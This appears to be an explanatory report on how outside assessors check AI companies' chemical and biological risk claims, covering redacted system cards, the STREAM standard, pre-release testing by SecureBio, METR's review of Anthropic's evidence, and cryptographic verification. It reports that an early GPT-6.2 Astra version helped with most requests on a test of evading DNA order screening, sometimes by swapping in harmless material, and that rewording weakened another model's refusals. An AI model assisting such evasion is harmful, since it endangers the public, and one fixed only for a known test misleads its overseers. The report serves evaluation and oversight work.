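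Ho and Berg reviewed eight companies and accepted that information hazards probably justified some secrecy about biology tests, but thought these hazards were "unlikely to be the full story". The cards also omitted harmless details, such as the range of possible scores and who had done the red teaming. For most tests without a public description, Ho and Berg could do little more than take the companies' word.

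Readers could see the questions in the public tests, but models were quickly approaching perfect scores on most of these tests. A low score on such a test is reassuring, but a high score could mean either that the model is dangerous or that the test is easy. Ho and Berg concluded that the evidence did not strongly show that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that it made the risk plausible enough to largely justify Anthropic's ASL-3 decision. They also found that Anthropic had shared the most, with ten biology evaluations for Opus 4 compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight companies had released no information on whether they had run any biology evaluations.

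The Norwegian research institute Simula tried a broader check on a later card. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or configurations unavailable to the public. Simula found similar limits at OpenAI and Google. It credited Anthropic with giving more information than either on comparisons with other models and on contamination, but criticised it for no longer disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. Simula's summary of the analysis doesn't mention biology redactions, but the same obstacles would prevent an outsider from rerunning a private biology test, even a harmless one.

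The Mythos 5.1 card gave readers enough information to test part of Anthropic's CB-2 conclusion. An independent review in September 2026 agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed that threshold, but found that the judgement relied heavily on a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts, one who was unusually strict or lenient could noticeably change the overall assessment.

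The reviewers also suspected that an automated task on designing RNA sequences had not drawn out the model's full ability. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it, while the model was limited to two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and an expert's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the humans had received 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model. Cost is a crude way to compare a person with a model, and a bigger budget might not have raised the score. Anthropic could show whether it would by publishing scores at several budgets, which would reveal little about how to misuse the model.

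Their strongest objection was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's biological and chemical risks, although it had given outsiders a near-final version to assess other risks, such as autonomy. Outside organisations had helped with the biology tests, but readers had no outside judgement on whether the full evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion.

### The STREAM standard

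*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. The researchers developed them after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria fall into six groups: the threat the test addresses, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation of the results. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing otherwise.

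Under the standard, a company may leave out hazardous details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and the report includes that party's statement about what it saw. Companies can also redact part of an item. In one invented sample question, McCaslin and colleagues remove the pathogen, the characteristic to be changed and the steps of the answer, but leave the structure of the question and the approximate length of the missing passages. They also state that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers can see that the test requires a long technical protocol without learning what is in it.

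STREAM scores measure only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the company describes it well enough for readers to see the flaws. The first version also doesn't fully cover red teaming or uplift studies, so a good score would not have settled the questions about the Opus 4 trial. All the required information must appear in the report itself, so Anthropic would lose points for referring readers to earlier cards for fuller descriptions, even if every detail is public somewhere.

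In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti's *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predated STREAM and were chosen partly because they were unusually detailed. At least one report partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria counted, but the descriptions of individual tests met far fewer. The best-described test in the Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

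Some of the gaps changed what a reader would conclude. Reed and colleagues added published human scores to Google DeepMind's chart and found that Gemini had beaten experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on a version of a virology test with one correct option per question, which suggested no progress. On the harder version that SecureBio later recommended, in which a model must pick every correct option, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35.

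### How much of the missing information is hazardous

Leaving out those two details protected no one, because the human scores were already published and the difference between the two formats of a test contains no biology. Of STREAM's 28 criteria, only about five cover information that could plausibly help an attacker if a company disclosed it in full: the threat model, the sample question, the human graders' instructions, the automated grader's prompt and the elicitation techniques. For most of these, a summary or a redacted version is enough to meet the standard. The other criteria cover things like the number of questions, the margin of error and the reasons for a conclusion. The count doesn't reflect how important each criterion is, though, and the sample question and elicitation techniques are among the most useful to a reader.

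Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports, and Reed and colleagues discuss three of them in detail:

- **Sample questions.** Companies may fear revealing dangerous information or contaminating future training data. Redaction deals with most of the first problem, as OpenAI had already shown in a 2024 study, and one published question contaminates far less than a whole test.
- **Full elicitation details.** These may help attackers and can be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing as much as possible and having an independent party confirm that the rest followed good practice.
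- **Results that would have changed the conclusion.** Reed and colleagues accept that a company may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole. It could still publish an example of a set of results that would have led it to a higher risk rating.

Secrecy can therefore explain much of the gap on elicitation, a small part of the gap on sample questions and almost none of the gap on reasoning. The three reports date from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed. But the Mythos 5.1 card, published 16 months after the Opus 4 card, had no sample question in its account of the virology test with images.

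Lack of time is a better excuse for some of the harmless omissions. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies write these reports on tight commercial schedules, with several teams under intense pressure. Many of the sample answers that McCaslin and colleagues drafted took only a few sentences. But most of the criteria apply to each test separately, so a card with ten biology tests would need well over a hundred such answers. A company could prepare many of them before the model is finished, since the number of questions, the human baseline and the grading method don't depend on the model's results.

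Companies could also keep a threshold private and still prove when they set it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a later proposal for reporting evaluations, would have developers explain their policy on information hazards and how they address the risk of leaving some evaluations unreported. It mentions cryptographic commitments as one option where full release isn't possible. Before running a test, the company would publish a hash, a short code computed from its private plan. An assessor who later received the plan could recompute the code and confirm that the company had not changed the threshold after seeing the score. The code would reveal nothing hazardous to the public, but only someone allowed to read the plan could check it.

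## How confidential access for outside assessors works

A company can give an outside assessor two kinds of confidential access. One lets the assessor test the model, often before release and with some safeguards switched off. The other lets the assessor read unpublished evidence, such as full test results, internal surveys and redacted passages. An assessor may get only one kind, and either kind alone leaves part of a system card's argument unchecked.

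| Claim behind the conclusion | Testing the model | Reading the company's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The test measures the right skill | Only indirectly, by comparing results with the assessor's own tests | Yes, if the assessor can read the tasks and the threat model |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Yes, given enough time and a version without safeguards | Partly: records show what the testers tried, not what else might have worked |
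| The score is right | Yes, if the assessor can rerun the company's test | Partly: the assessor can check the grading but relies on the company's records |
| The threshold is sensible | No | Yes |
| The conclusion follows | Only if the results contradict it | Yes |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) warns that a review of methods can't catch mistakes that happen while a test is running. Documents about safeguards have a similar weakness, because they describe the intended design and not what is operating. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers. A reviewer who read an accurate description of the classifiers would have had no reason to suspect the gap. A tester using the public product would probably have missed it too, since it affected contractors'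 chats.

### Testing a model before release

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's latest flagship model. SecureBio received access on October 26, 2026, and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. OpenAI suggested how to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

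All the versions used the same underlying model with different safeguards. The production versions had both trained refusals and classifiers, which work outside the model. Other versions had the biology classifiers switched off, leaving only the trained refusals. A "railfree" version had neither.

Assessors want a version of the model without safeguards because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. In April, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with its classifiers off but its trained refusals in place. The model refused so many tasks in a protein-design test that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining answers.

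GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on SecureBio's virology test with its classifiers off, roughly three points above the earlier GPT-6 Astra and far above the expert baseline of 21.6 per cent. It improved modestly on a test about human pathogens but scored lower on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. The railfree version scored 69.8 per cent on a test of evading DNA order screening, slightly below the 72.8 per cent of its GPT-6 counterpart. SecureBio concluded that the model was still highly capable but not a distinct step up in biology.

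SecureBio's most important finding was about refusals on the screening test:

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Trained refusals | Biology classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | Yes | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated version | Yes | Off | 100% |
| Railfree version | No | Off | 0% |
| Three production versions | Yes | On | 100% |

The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none of the requests on this test, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them even without classifiers. It sometimes replaced the dangerous material in a request with something harmless and then helped, but SecureBio warned that the help could still transfer to harmful material. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied the updated version.

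The production versions refused throughout, so an outsider testing the finished product would have found nothing wrong. The classifiers hid the weakness in the trained refusals. That weakness still matters, because attackers may get past the classifiers and a company may switch them off for trusted users.

The perfect result after the correction is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI knew which test had exposed the problem. A narrow fix could raise refusals on that test without changing how the model handles similar requests. Testing the model on tasks OpenAI had never seen would help show whether the fix works more broadly.

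### Reading the unpublished evidence

In spring 2026, METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. In it, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey asking 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, given modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

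According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring for faster AI research. METR also used material from its earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. For that review, METR (2026) received the unredacted report, and its findings covered the redactions.

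The survey questions were a serious weakness. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so even if all 16 employees had chosen it, each could have believed the chance was 45 per cent. METR also thought the survey's title and wording might have encouraged employees to understate the model's abilities.

METR also found an inaccuracy in Anthropic's statement that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Five had initially given less reassuring answers, as the system card disclosed, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Testing the model could not have revealed this error. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement and prepared a second version of its review on that basis.

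METR also disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning. It argued that a model that can't fully automate AI research might still speed it up dramatically while people choose the direction, which could create much the same danger. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields without explicitly arguing why. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations and Opus 4.6's months in public use. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

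METR worked under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review, and METR could tell readers if it did. Anthropic also had a general veto over publication, but it redacted nothing and let the review be published. METR hopes to limit such control to redactions in future.

The section METR reviewed relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR didn't judge whether it was appropriate for Anthropic to leave that evidence out. METR also didn't review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, fields in which it says it lacks expertise. In a later assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published in November 2026, METR reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

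SecureBio has written its own report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report, covering biology. The independent reviewers who noted that Mythos 5.1 had no outside biology assessment cited SecureBio's report as an example to follow. They argued that an assessor could reach and publish conclusions about the risk if it had all the unpublished data behind the company's decision and answers to follow-up questions.

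For the CB-2 decision, an outside assessor with confidential access could publish the missing count of serious errors in the model's plans and how much the experts disagreed. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but did not.

### Rules for assessors and companies

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations, has a standard, AEF-1, for independent assessments. SecureBio helped write it and has published its own principles for applying and extending it. Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction, but they have no authority to remove results for being unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds hazardous biology, and decides what to withhold using its BioTIER refusal list, advice from academics,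 civil society and governments, or both. If it redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

That statement lets readers know whether the conclusion depends on the removed passages, which a company's own redaction notice usually doesn't. For example, a notice that reads "We removed two passages for public safety" leaves out whether the conclusion would be the same without them. Even with the statement, readers still have to trust the person who read the passages.

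Under the same principles, SecureBio asks for model versions without safety filters or safety training, discloses which versions it received, and promises to say publicly if its access was inadequate. It keeps some test tasks entirely private and compares results on them with results on the rest to detect contamination. Developers get only overall statistics, so that they can't tune a model to particular tasks. The principles bind only SecureBio, so a developer that objects to them can hire another assessor or go without one.

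Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four assurance levels that would tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for the most capable AI systems.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more unpublished information, relies less on the company's own statements and covers risks across the whole company. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
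- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** require methods that don't yet exist. At the top level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

Even at AAL-2, an auditor couldn't rule out that a company had hidden an important result. Labelling audits by level would at least stop a company from presenting a week of model testing as an inspection of the whole company. If material is too sensitive to copy, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team read it, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full audit report, while the public would receive a summary or a redacted version.

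The Frontier Model Forum leaves much more to the companies. It calls outside assessment useful "where appropriate" and lets developers choose when to involve assessors and how deeply. It also says assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary. This protects secrets, but the company must decide in advance what is necessary, and an assessor often learns what to ask for only after seeing the first documents. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions during its sabotage review.

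According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a law signed in July 2026 makes Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors can examine how a company handles evidence and redactions, but they can't review every model before release in an annual audit, because system cards may appear only three weeks apart.

### Verifying a score without revealing the test

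Some researchers want to let outsiders check results with less reliance on a trusted reader. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing a benchmark's questions with only a hash of each correct answer. Anyone with access to the model could then check a company's score without the answer key by running the questions, hashing the model's answers and counting the matches.

Hashing the answers works only for short answers with one agreed wording, because a synonym produces a different hash. It wouldn't suit a test that asks a model to plan an experiment or explain why one failed. If a question has only a few plausible answers, an attacker can hash each of them until one matches. A deliberately slow hash slows this down but doesn't prevent it. The attacker could also use the hash to confirm a model's guess, and publishing the questions also carries some risk.

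*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) proposes running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents even its operator can't normally read. The developer supplies the model and the assessor supplies the test, and neither has to show its material to the other. The hardware produces the score and a signed record of which model, test and code it used. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and used it to run benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta.

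The signed record would prevent a company from reporting a false score or secretly testing a weaker model, but it would not show that the test measured the right skill, that the prompts brought out the model's full ability, or that the threshold was sensible. Users would also have to trust the hardware manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware. Uplift studies and expert red teaming are even harder to verify this way, because people do much of the work outside the computer.

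### Whether the public can rely on assessors

A company that chooses and pays its assessor can pick a lenient one. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money for other assessments. It discloses which arrangement applies and never accepts payment that depends on the results. Refusing such payment removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but an assessor may still worry about losing future access. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and research into other ways of paying auditors.

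Governments can also fund outside assessors. SecureBio belongs to a group that won a three-year contract to help the European Commission monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI, and it earlier won one from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Public funding reduces dependence on the companies, but it doesn't solve the shortage of qualified assessors. SecureBio supplies tests that Anthropic uses, assesses OpenAI's models and will provide tests to the Commission. A blind spot in its virology test could therefore affect a company's own results, an outside assessment and a regulator's check.

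Independent assessors may also have little power. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio complains that access varies between developers, that companies often set the scope of testing, and that nothing requires them to act on the findings. OpenAI did correct the refusal problem in GPT-6.2 Astra. But SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 per cent of high-risk BioTIER prompts, compared with more than 90 per cent for the best models. SecureBio found this after trusted organisations had begun using the model, too late to affect its initial release. SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biology tests for any model it buys, and to offer some liability protection to developers that submit to testing and fix the problems found.

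Short access periods also limit what assessors can find. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026. Three of its experts spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversations with the model and found that different wording could sometimes weaken its refusals. As SecureBio acknowledged, they didn't systematically test whether a determined user could get past the safeguards. Its work on GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days from first access to final report, but only seven of those came after the updated versions arrived. OpenAI launched the model four days after the final report, which left little time to fix any newly found problems.

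Reviews of written evidence can take longer because they don't have to finish before a launch. METR received the supplementary material on March 6, sent Anthropic the finished versions of its review on April 27, and published them on May 8 (METR, 2026). Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months by then, so the review came too late to inform the decision to release it, though it could still improve Anthropic's next survey.

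A veto over publication is harder to defend than a power to redact, because a company can protect a dangerous detail by removing a sentence. It needs a veto only to block the rest of the review. A veto may also influence what an assessor writes, even if the company never uses it. Under METR's agreement, Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. This was a useful protection because outsiders would have known to ask why if the review had never appeared.

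Confidential access also requires the public to trust the assessor, since readers can't inspect the evidence. One reason to trust METR and SecureBio is that they have published unfavourable findings. METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning while Anthropic held a veto, and SecureBio disclosed a failure that OpenAI had already corrected. But readers can judge only published assessments, and a veto or a confidential contract may prevent the worst results from being published.

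A second assessor reading the same evidence would provide a better check, especially if it used different experts and had no financial ties to the first. Brundage and colleagues also propose an independent body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of US public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. It would also need to read the redacted material to tell whether an auditor had wrongly accepted a redaction.
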